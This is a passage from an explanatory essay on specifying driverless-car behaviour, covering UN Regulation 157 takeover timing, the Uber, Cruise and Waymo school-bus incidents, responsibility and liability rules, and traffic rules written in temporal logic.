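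The collision supports the second premise mainly because of how engineers designed the system, rather than because software is unpredictable. A person who asks for a car that does not hit pedestrians would never think to add "and keep the position history when the label changes". That requirement exists only because engineers chose to label objects and to predict their paths from the labels. A more complex design contains more such choices, and each can depart from what people intended.

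### What machine learning adds

Philip Koopman has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the usual model for engineering a safe system, in which developers work down from requirements to components and then back up through matching tests. Nolte and colleagues reply that learning is not the only thing that breaks it. They regard the open environment as the root cause of the difficulties that affect automated driving in general, because developers would have incomplete knowledge of the street however they built the car.

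Their earlier example of a pedestrian hidden between parked cars shows how they would trace such a problem. They first analyse the car's behaviour against the safety goal of preventing collisions with vulnerable road users, and so find that hidden areas were not specified before anyone considers how to build the software. Developers then add hidden areas to the car's model of the world and require the car to be able to respond to road users it cannot yet see.

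The analysis reaches machine learning only at this stage. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on road vehicles and artificial intelligence, covers the safety of components whose behaviour human knowledge does not completely define. The requirement to label hidden areas in the training set belongs at this level. It differs from SMIRK's requirement to include images of partly hidden pedestrians, because better recognition of partly visible people does not help when the car has to slow down for a gap that looks empty.

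ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for developers to monitor a learned component throughout its life. But it assumes that they have already analysed the safety of the whole vehicle and written requirements for it. It requires them to trace the learned component's requirements back to the vehicle's, without giving a specific method. A team could therefore follow the standard carefully and still build a high-quality data set for the wrong behaviour.

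The Tempe crash mostly supports Nolte and colleagues, since programmers writing every rule by hand could have made the same omissions about crossings and position history. But it also shows that not every omission can be blamed on the open environment. Uber knew that people cross away from marked crossings, because its operators had encountered this and its training covered it, but the company did not build this into the software's predictions.

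SMIRK roughly shows what learning adds by itself, because its simulated environment is almost closed. With one pedestrian, eight human figures and perfect weather, hardly any unknown conditions remain. The developers still needed permitted error rates, requirements on the training images and a way to detect unfamiliar input. Nolte and colleagues accept that such problems are specific to learned components, because engineers cannot readily inspect how these work and a slight change of input can sharply change their output. It seems that learning mainly makes it harder to show that the car meets its specification, and that the specification itself is incomplete more because the environment is open.

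### Redundancy, plausibility checks and limits on learning

Different sensors have different weaknesses, so developers combine them. The benefit depends on how the car handles disagreements between sensors. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 5% of pedestrians, independently. If the car brakes when either detects someone, it misses only 0.25% of pedestrians but reacts to both sensors' false alarms. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but raises the share of missed pedestrians to nearly 10%. Uber's vehicle combined a laser scanner, radar and cameras, and still produced the changing labels.

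A separate braking system offers more independence. The Volvo had one from the factory, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no rule for which command the brakes should follow if the systems conflicted. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which system should take priority and left the factory system on. Redundancy therefore adds component costs and further requirements on how the parts work together.

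Plausibility checks compare the software's output with things developers know. One check in SMIRK rejects detections of pedestrians in mid-air, and another rejects images unlike its training data. The second reduces needless braking, but it could also reject a real person with an unfamiliar outline. That may be tolerable while a driver is watching. A driverless car would need a different default, such as slowing down for any unfamiliar object in its lane, and would make more unnecessary stops as a result. When Waymo asks a remote assistant to confirm that a dark junction is safe, a person performs the plausibility check. The drawback of this practice became clear when the requests piled up in San Francisco.

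Burton and colleagues also describe limiting learned components to narrow, well-defined tasks with a restricted effect on safety. Where a city has installed traffic signals that transmit their status, the car would not need to read them by camera. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* proposes a *safety envelope*, in which conventionally programmed software enforces a simpler and stricter rule alongside the learned component. The rule might be to avoid every object, which removes the need to define a pedestrian. The car would then brake for some harmless objects, and it would still need learned recognition to anticipate that a person, unlike a bollard, may suddenly change direction. If the car also learns its driving decisions from examples, the envelope has to constrain its manoeuvres as well.

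## What the specification must contain once the driver is gone

The third premise in the argument for the semantic gap is that no driver remains to decide what to do in cases nobody listed. Burton and colleagues add that without a backup driver, the specification must state what the system does in every situation, including those where it cannot reach a completely safe state. The premise is clearly weaker for a Level 3 car, which has someone in the driving seat, than for an empty robotaxi.

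### What drivers do without being told

Drivers are expected to stop and look under the car when they feel a bump, cross a solid line to get round a broken-down van, follow a police officer's hand signals and help people who are hurt. Carmakers have not had to specify this behaviour. Traffic law requires some of it, but legislators could assume that their readers already knew what a bump or an injury was.

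The table below shows what happens to four of these tasks. The Level 3 entries are based on *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorways. Level 4 vehicles come under several sets of rules, including *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) and a global UN regulation on automated driving that governments adopted on 24 June 2026. UN officials expect the new regulation to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

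| What a driver does | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges exceptions | Developers specify some, and the driver takes over for others | Developers specify them, or specify when the vehicle asks a remote assistant |
| Obeys police officers | The system must respond to police vehicles, and may hand over | The system must detect instructions, and developers must arrange a response |
| Checks after a bump | The system must notice the collision, respond and hand over | The system and remote staff must work out what the vehicle hit |
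| Helps the injured | The driver still does this | The company must decide whether the vehicle stays put and who calls for help |

Even at Level 3, some exceptions have become written requirements. Regulation 157 allows a suitably equipped car to move partly into the next lane to get round an obstacle, but only if a full lane change is impossible and the manoeuvre does not increase the risk. The car should aim to keep the extra sideways acceleration to 1 m/s² or less. It may also leave its lane to clear a path for an ambulance where national rules or the "common practise" of other road users require this, so developers have to find out what drivers in each country commonly do.

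Regulators found it hard to agree on how automated vehicles should respond to police officers. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the new UN regulation distinguishes between features that need a *fallback user*, who must be ready to take over, and features that do not. In April 2026, Britain proposed guidance requiring every system to have strategies for detecting and responding to officers' instructions, such as "pull over", "avoid this road" and "do not overtake" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A system with a fallback user could hand control to that person. Manufacturers could also rely on remote staff or let the officer drive the vehicle.

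A separate change request, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, would have made the system itself always responsible for both detecting and responding to instructions, and removed the examples of remote intervention. A later proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would accept switching the system off so that someone else can comply. These versions differ on how much of the problem posed by the officer at the red light developers must solve in software. All of them still require the system to notice that the officer is giving an instruction.

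### Ten seconds to take over

Regulation 157 applies on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The top speed is 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place. When the system cannot continue, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a *transition demand*.

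| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The driver gets a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Any film on the car's screen stops, and the car keeps driving. |
| By 4 seconds | The warning becomes more insistent, with vibration if the car is moving. |
| From 10 seconds | If the driver has not responded, the car starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. It switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally by no more than 4 m/s². |
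| After stopping | The system switches off. The hazard lights stay on, and the car cannot move off without manual input. |

The car should stop wherever the risk is lowest, which could be on the hard shoulder or in its own lane. If it has a severe failure, it may begin stopping at once instead of waiting ten seconds.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds, and braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must make the takeover request early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. A car that keeps its speed up must therefore make the request more than half a kilometre before the exit.

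It can take longer if the driver has fallen asleep. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning, which may continue for 15 seconds before it must issue the takeover request. With the ten seconds and the braking time added, the car may drive for about a minute and cover more than 2 km with nobody able to help. For that minute, its specification has to be as complete as that of a Level 4 motorway vehicle.

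The system must also "recognise all situations in which it needs to transition the control back", and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation. The regulation's examples of unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. A driver can therefore handle an unlisted situation only if the system recognises that something is wrong, or if the driver happens to be looking and intervenes. A Level 3 specification can omit how to handle many unusual situations, but it still has to cover how to detect them.

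The regulation has changed since 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) summarises a supplement that limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can handle the speed of approaching vehicles, and revises the wording on the system's status after an engine restart. The summary mentions no change to the time limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a further proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the new global regulation.

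### Stop if unsure

One objection to the third premise is that a Level 4 vehicle does not need human judgement for unlisted cases if it can stop instead. A rule to stop in every unlisted case does formally complete the specification. The European Commission's rules define a minimal risk condition as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash".

Developers have to specify where the vehicle stops, how it detects its own uncertainty, and what would allow it to move again. A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows why these details matter. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before stopping again with her still underneath.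 She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned a review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published it in January 2024 with a technical report by the engineering firm Exponent. The car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to get out of traffic after a side impact. The woman's legs were in a camera's view and the software briefly detected them, but it did not classify or track her after the impact. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

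A rule to "stop if unsure" would not have helped, because the car had already stopped and its software registered no doubt about where the pedestrian was. The wrong classification was a performance insufficiency. The specification also seems to have been insufficient, because it allowed the car to move after a collision without first confirming that nobody was underneath. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their response after a crash. Its recall notice to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, described the defect as a car pulling over when staying still would have been better.

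The collision also shows that the definition of a minimal risk condition is too narrow, because it does not cover someone who is already under the wheels. The Cruise car did end up stable and stopped, and a stationary car at the roadside may be less likely to crash than one in a traffic lane.

Regulation 157 relies on the driver after a collision. If national traffic rules require a response, the system must issue a takeover request, and the driver can get out and look. A robotaxi has nobody on board to do this. The European rules allow an operator, on board or remote, to ask a vehicle that has completed a minimal risk manoeuvre to move to a better place at up to 6 km/h. This involves a person in the decision again, but a remote operator sees only what the sensors show, and 6 km/h is far too fast if someone is under the vehicle. Remote staff can also make mistakes, as when one in Austin wrongly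 cleared a robotaxi to pass a stopped school bus.

Developers cannot solve the problem by making every vehicle stay where it stops. Stationary robotaxis delayed emergency services during San Francisco's power cut, and the new UN regulation prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic. German rules go further and require a vehicle to leave the road immediately if its "risk minimal state" endangers road safety or traffic flow. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), who describe this rule in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, call it contradictory, since even the state with the least risk carries some.

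Stopping is a useful default in many cases and probably prevents a good deal of harm. But to specify it properly, a developer has to distinguish between a minor bump, a person under the car and an ambulance waiting behind, and the default was supposed to make these judgements unnecessary.

Human drivers, however, do not always supply what the specification leaves out. The driver who first hit the pedestrian in San Francisco fled the scene. A driverless car that reliably stops, stays put when it should and calls for help would do better than some human drivers.

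### Control, knowledge and blame

Three kinds of responsibility are easy to confuse after a crash like this. *Moral blame* depends on whether someone deserves criticism. *Legal liability* determines who must pay compensation or face a penalty. *Engineering duty* is the work that developers and operators owe other people before and after a crash, such as analysing hazards and repairing defects. A company may have to pay compensation even when nobody deserves blame, and an engineer may have a duty to fix a defect that nobody could have foreseen.

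The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a *responsibility gap* in 2004, for cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine to be responsible for what it does. Burton and colleagues explain it through two conditions for moral blame, which go back to Aristotle. A person must have had relevant control over an action, so that it reflected what they intended (the control condition), and relevant understanding of the action and its likely consequences (the knowledge condition).

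An incomplete specification can weaken both conditions, control and knowledge, for the manufacturer. Its engineers control a driverless car mainly through what they specify and build, so if they cannot put their intentions into the specification, the car may not behave as they intend. They also cannot foresee everything a complex system will do on an unpredictable street, and in borderline cases they may not even know what it should do. Burton and colleagues give the example of crossing a solid line to get round an obstacle, which may be illegal, but refusing to cross could obstruct traffic and lead to a rear-end collision.

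They consider this kind of case more realistic than the *trolley problem*, a thought experiment about whether to steer a runaway vehicle towards one person to save five. Engineers try to avoid such dilemmas by designing vehicles to drive cautiously, and the thought experiment leaves out small differences between situations that can affect which action is right.

The argument is convincing for harms that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, but there are fewer of these than it may seem. Burton and colleagues accept that negligent ignorance is no excuse. Uber knew that people cross roads away from marked crossings, and Cruise's engineers could have foreseen that a person might be under a car after a collision, even if they could not have predicted the exact sequence of events.

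A manufacturer also decides whether to put a vehicle on the road, knowing that the specification is incomplete. This makes it responsible for taking the risk, though perhaps not for each harm that results. If the risk was reasonable and the manufacturer had looked hard for omissions, a pedestrian could be badly hurt without anyone deserving much blame.

Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, reply that people can design responsibility into the system. By "system" they mean the drivers, companies and regulations as well as the vehicle. Their theory of *meaningful human control* does not require anyone to steer or to press a stop button, and instead has two conditions:

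- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. At the red light, for example, the car's behaviour would change when the officer had a good reason to wave it through.
- **Tracing.** It is possible to connect any potentially dangerous event to a human actor. The theory is concerned with that person's abilities as well as their place in the chain of command.

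Some philosophers distinguish gaps in blame from gaps in other kinds of responsibility. People may be unable to explain the behaviour of a system they belong to, officials may be unable to account for it in public, and engineers may be unable to meet their obligations to prevent harm. Better explanations of the software's decisions would address only some of these gaps. Other philosophers deny that the gaps are new or important.

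The tracking condition does not avoid the semantic gap. A car cannot respond to an officer's reasons if its developers never provided for officers, so meeting the condition requires much of the same work as completing the specification. The tracing condition seems more practical. Before launch, a company could name a person who understands how the car behaves after a collision and has the authority to delay the launch. That would not guarantee good behaviour, but it would make it harder for an omission to be no one's responsibility.

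Anyone named as responsible must also have real influence over the system. Santoni de Sio and colleagues warn that people can remain formally "in the loop", or legally liable, without being able to steer a system effectively. After the Tempe crash, the vehicle's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. She had failed to watch the road, but she had not chosen to have the system discard the pedestrian's position history or delay braking.

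### Who answers in law

Legislators can assign duties without first settling who deserves blame. Britain, Germany and California have done so in different ways.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 transfers most responsibility for the driving to an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer. The person in the driving seat, the *user-in-charge*, is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself, but loses this immunity if they do not take over within the time allowed after a request. On trips without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator has its own duties. The Act requires vehicles to meet an acceptable standard of safety, which ministers must set with reference to careful and competent human drivers. As Nolte and colleagues note, a vehicle counts as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably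 low, so an occasional infraction does not necessarily mean it fails the test.

German law keeps more duties with named people. At Level 3, the person who switches the system on remains the legal driver. They may turn their attention away from the road but must take over without delay on request or when the need is obvious. At Level 4, the law divides duties between the manufacturer, the vehicle's owner and a *technical supervisor*, a person who can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle from a distance. The vehicle must be able to comply with traffic rules by itself. Nolte and colleagues argue that, if this requirement is read literally, a vehicle could lose its permit after a single violation. Human drivers can appeal to a general duty of careful and considerate behaviour when they depart from a specific rule, but developers cannot be sure that a court would accept the same defence.

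In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, opposes transferring responsibility to users while a system is driving. The British immunity fits this position better than the German rule for Level 3, although both require the user to respond to the system's prompts.

Police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo vehicle after an illegal U-turn in September 2025 and let it go because there was no driver to ticket. Under Assembly Bill 1777, a state law that took effect in July 2026, an officer can issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" rather than an ordinary traffic fine. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV. The notice matters mainly because the DMV can restrict the manufacturer's permit, as it did when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November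 2026.

These rules on traffic offences do not settle who compensates an injured person. Burton and colleagues call the risk that victims have to bear their own losses the *liability gap*. In Britain, a separate 2018 law makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In Germany, the owner is generally liable for damage even if not at fault. Neither approach requires the victim to prove who was responsible for an omission in the specification.

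Penalties may also concern what a company tells regulators. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, both because it considered the cars unsafe and because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The fine was for the false report rather than for Cruise's specification of what a car should do after a crash.

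The new UN regulation addresses the engineering duty more directly by requiring manufacturers to run an audited safety management system throughout the vehicle's life, and to monitor and report the vehicle's performance on the road (UN News, 2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and adds that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. Manufacturers therefore still have to work out what the collision requirement means for a particular vehicle and place.

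According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE proposed guidance on applying this requirement during approval. After any collision in road or confirmatory tests that involved the system, the manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause. If the system had contributed, the manufacturer would have to show how it had dealt with the causes before the vehicle could be approved. This duty would apply whether or not anyone was to blame.

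## A hard example: robotaxis and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The rule is easy to state, and anyone who designs a driverless car for American streets knows it, so the difficulty of listing every condition in an open environment is a poor excuse for breaking it. Waymo's vehicles still passed stopped school buses many times in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, some of them after the company had changed their software to prevent it.

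### What a vehicle needs to obey the rule

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) summarises Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code as requiring drivers to stop, and remain stopped, when they approach a stopped school bus that is showing its stop signals. Georgia's law has the same core requirement. All 50 states require traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus on a two-lane road without a median, but their rules differ for four-lane roads and roads with medians, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

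The signals are flashing red lights and a *stop arm*, a stop sign that swings out from the driver's side of the bus. To obey the rule, a vehicle has to do at least the following:

- recognise that the vehicle ahead is a school bus and not a city bus
- tell whether the red lights are flashing or the stop arm is out
- work out whether the rule applies on this road and in its own direction of travel
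- stop before it reaches the bus
- stay there until the bus has switched off the lights and folded in the arm, even if other traffic moves.

How well a vehicle can see a school bus's signals depends on the direction it approaches from. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, and the stop arm was on the far side of the bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the vehicle first stopped, then steered around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and drove away past the arm.

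Developers also have to decide exactly when the duty begins and ends. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of questions to Waymo, covers even passing a bus that has only begun to extend its stop arm or is just finishing.

### Two requirements in conflict

Atlanta's schools recorded six violations by Waymo vehicles between May and 11 November 2025 (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). Austin's schools counted 19 between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*).

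Waymo traced the problem to another of its own requirements. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its vehicles have features that stop them from holding up *priority vehicles*, which include public buses and school buses. While a vehicle was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the vehicle as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the vehicle then drove on to clear the way. The features already existed, but the problem appeared only with a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the vehicles predict other road users' intentions.

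The requirements "stay stopped for a school bus with flashing lights" and "do not hold up a bus" are both reasonable, and they conflict only if the software predicts that the bus is about to move while children are still boarding. The old software apparently did not predict this, so the lack of a clear priority between the two requirements did no visible harm. Engineers then changed a part of the software that has no obvious connection with school buses, and this altered how the vehicles behaved around them.

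Waymo found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. It installed revised software on all the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The revised software no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo linked the earlier behaviour to 12 citations and said it had caused no collisions.

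This explanation probably does not cover every violation. Atlanta's count begins in May, months before the release that Waymo blames, and the first event that Waymo attributes to the defect was on 22 September. The defect in the recall report affects vehicles that are already stopped or stopping, but Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for Austin's schools, says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that some vehicles did not stop.

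### Violations after the repair

On 20 November 2025, Austin's school district complained that five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo assured it on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one case, the vehicle drove past the bus while a student was still in the road, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). These five violations are weak evidence against the new software, because Waymo was still installing it and the vehicles involved may have had the old version.

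The later violations are harder to explain. In early December the school district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo tested two of its cars there for four hours. Hafezizadeh says two or three more violations followed. Austin's count of violations reached 24 by mid-January, and Atlanta's reached nine by the end of the month. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports another case on 25 March.

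On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to NHTSA's filing, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, "a majority of incidents" occurred after the date of the remedy. The query will also look for the causes of these later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found that the repair failed.

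The schools' own figures show 25 violations up to mid-November 2025 and only about nine afterwards, which would not suggest that most incidents came later. NHTSA presumably counted incidents that the schools did not publish, and its broad definition may include some that led to no citation. Outsiders cannot check this because the total is confidential in the filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post on the query.

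The repair could have helped even if most of the incidents came after it. Suppose, with invented figures, that there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair and 30 in the 30 weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the repair, but the rate fell from about 2.2 a week to one.

### The wrong answer on 12 January

NTSB's preliminary findings describe one of the later incidents. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided street in Austin with two through-lanes in each direction. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

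Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo vehicle sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo vehicle then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, the Waymo vehicle and five others passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

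The assistant's answer was wrong, so human error is part of the explanation. But Waymo's developers decide when the vehicle sends a question, how the question is worded, which images the assistant sees and what the vehicle does with the answer. In this case, a single "No" was enough for the vehicle to start moving.

The question may be a weakness because it covers two things at once. "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off. Developers could split the question, require a second opinion before the robotaxi moves, or have the robotaxi wait until the bus drives off whenever its software detects that the signals may be on. Each option would cause some needless waiting, and waiting robotaxis caused a lot of trouble during the San Francisco power cut. But a school bus usually finishes loading soon, and wrongly passing one endangers children, so it makes sense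 to accept many needless waits to prevent one wrong departure.

Rare mistakes by assistants can add up in a large fleet. Waymo says its vehicles meet school buses thousands of times a week. To use two invented figures, if vehicles asked for help in 1,000 of those encounters and assistants gave a wrong "No" once in 1,000 answers, one vehicle a week would drive past a bus on average. For comparison, Austin's schools were counting an average of 1.5 violations a week in November 2025.

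### Which diagnosis fits

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement to stop | Very little, since many of the vehicles slowed or stopped first | The written requirements |
| Failed perception | Some vehicles reportedly never stopped, and one asked whether the signals were active | Records of what the software detected |
| Wrong condition for moving again | Waymo's account of the recalled defect, and the effect of a single "No" on 12 January | The criteria that vehicles and assistants use |
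| Human error | The assistant's answer on 12 January | What the assistant saw, and how many other incidents involved one |

The best-supported explanation is a wrong condition for moving again, which fits both the recalled defect and the incident on 12 January. In the recalled defect, vehicles moved because the software determined that they were in the way, while on 12 January the software acted on a wrong answer. A repair that dealt only with the first cause would leave the second in place.

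Failed perception may have contributed to the 12 January incident, because a vehicle that had identified the state of the lights with high confidence would seem to have no reason to query an assistant. But Waymo may require its vehicles to query an assistant in certain situations regardless of confidence. In its letter, NHTSA asks how Waymo's vehicles and assistants decide whether to proceed past a stopped bus, and the answer would help distinguish these explanations.

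Much of this evidence may stay private. In NHTSA's separate investigation of a collision with a child in Santa Monica, the public copy of Waymo's reply leaves at least some of the answers to NHTSA's questions blank. NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the Austin incidents. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected its final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in January 2026.

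### A recall as a revised specification

A traditional recall sends cars back to a dealer for repair. Waymo owns all the vehicles in this recall and had finished updating them more than three weeks before it filed, so the filing did not change how they drove. It did put a revision of the specification on the public record, where anyone can read which software versions had the defect, what Waymo thinks caused it and which behaviour should come first.

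Waymo might not have filed a recall without a prompt from the regulator. Its safety committee decided to change the software on 30 October. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether the company planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), and eight days later Waymo decided on one. According to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, Waymo has since said it favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to driving software that companies can keep updating.

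The recall report lacks detail as a specification. It mentions "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses without describing them, and it sets no target for reducing violations by which to judge the repair. The software could meet the stated remedy while the vehicles kept passing stopped buses for some other reason.

Waymo could also have changed where and when its vehicles drive. Austin's schools asked it to keep them off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm, which is more than eight hours a day. The company refused, as FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports. It did introduce a pause over freeway construction zones, which was meant to last until it had identified and dealt with the root causes, according to the recall report from Waymo (2026). Such a restriction can protect people before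 anyone knows the cause, whereas a software repair depends on the right diagnosis.

### What field monitoring must record

Austin's bus drivers had not reported any of the violations. The district found them by reviewing footage from its bus cameras after the incident in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. These cameras catch illegal passes well, but they cannot show why the vehicle moved, so judging the repair also requires records from the vehicles.

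| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Every encounter with a stopped school bus, including uneventful ones | Whether violations became rarer per encounter |
| The software version in each vehicle | Whether the vehicle had the repair |
| The state of the bus's signals and what the software detected | Whether perception failed |
| The predicted movements of others and the vehicle's planned path | Whether the old conflict between requirements returned |
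| Questions to remote assistants, their answers and the video | Whether bad advice set the vehicle moving |
| Needless waits | Whether the repair made the vehicle too hesitant |

In its letter, NHTSA asks Waymo for information on all of these except needless waits. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that the update made its vehicles better than human drivers around school buses. The number of encounters matters most for judging that claim. Cameras on Austin's 519 buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. Waymo's 24 illegal passes in about five months are probably less than 1% of the total for that period. This would be a good record if its vehicles made up 5% of the traffic meeting those buses, and a bad one if they made up 0.1%.

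Waymo also says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is fairly good evidence of improvement, at least in Austin, because the period includes the first months of a new school year, and Austin's cameras caught 19 violations in the same months of 2025. However, the period also includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on a camera recording the violation and the police acting on it. Waymo's claim is compatible with NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the recall repair if many of them happened between November 2025 and March 2026. In that case, a later change probably did more than the repair, and Waymo has not said publicly what that change was.

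## Traffic law written as formal logic

The Texas law on stopped school buses is largely about the order of events. A driver must stop and stay stopped until the bus switches off its signals. Many of Waymo's vehicles stopped but drove on before the signals were off. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually or within a time limit. Engineers can write a traffic rule as a temporal logic formula, and a computer can then check whether a drive satisfies it.

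*Formal methods to comply with rules* (2022), a review of this field, covers three uses of such formulas. In *monitoring*, a program checks whether a single recorded or planned drive obeys the formula. In *verification*, engineers try to prove that a design obeys it in every situation their model includes. In *synthesis*, a program constructs a drive that obeys it. All three depend on the formula matching what people intended the rule to mean.

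### Always, eventually and by how much

A formula is built from *predicates*, statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the vehicle is in the right-hand lane". Temporal operators specify when the predicates must be true.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G | Always, from now on | G(no collision) |
| F | Eventually, now or later | F(back in the right-hand lane) |
| O | Once, now or earlier | O(stopped) |
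| G₀₋₃ | Throughout the next three seconds | G₀₋₃(stopped) |

The simplest version, linear temporal logic, can express order but not duration. It can express "stop before crossing", but "stop for three seconds" requires *metric temporal logic*, which adds time limits.

*Signal temporal logic* also provides a *robustness score*, which measures the margin by which a drive meets or breaks a rule. Each predicate becomes an inequality. "Drive at 50 km/h or less" becomes 50 − speed ≥ 0, and the left-hand side is the score. If a car drives at 48, 52 and then 47 km/h, its scores are 2, −2 and 3. The score for "always" is the lowest of these, −2, so the car exceeded the limit by 2 km/h. The score for "eventually" is the highest, 3. The score for two conditions joined by "and" is the lower of their two scores, and "not" reverses a score's sign.

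*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) explains why a score helps software that plans a vehicle's path. If every available path breaks some rule, a yes-or-no verdict gives the software little guidance, whereas a score lets it prefer a small violation to a large one. But the standard score ignores duration, so a car that exceeds the limit by 2 km/h for one second scores the same as one that does so for an hour. Halder and colleagues propose a measure that combines the size of a violation with its timing.

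### Stopping at a stop sign

A German stop sign tells drivers to stop and give way. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, split this into two rules. With shorter names for the predicates, their formula for stopping is:

G((*crossing the line* ∧ *stop sign* ∧ ¬*traffic light*) ⇒ O(G₀₋₃(*at the line* ∧ *stopped*)))

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "if … then". In words, if a vehicle crosses the line at a stop sign and no working traffic light controls the junction, it must already have stood at the line for three seconds. So the stop sign applies again if the traffic lights fail.

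| Predicate | Definition |
|---|---|
| At the line | The line is in front of the vehicle and less than 1 metre away |
| Stopped | The speed is at most 0.1 m/s in either direction |
| Crossing the line | The vehicle is at the line now, and no longer at the next time step |

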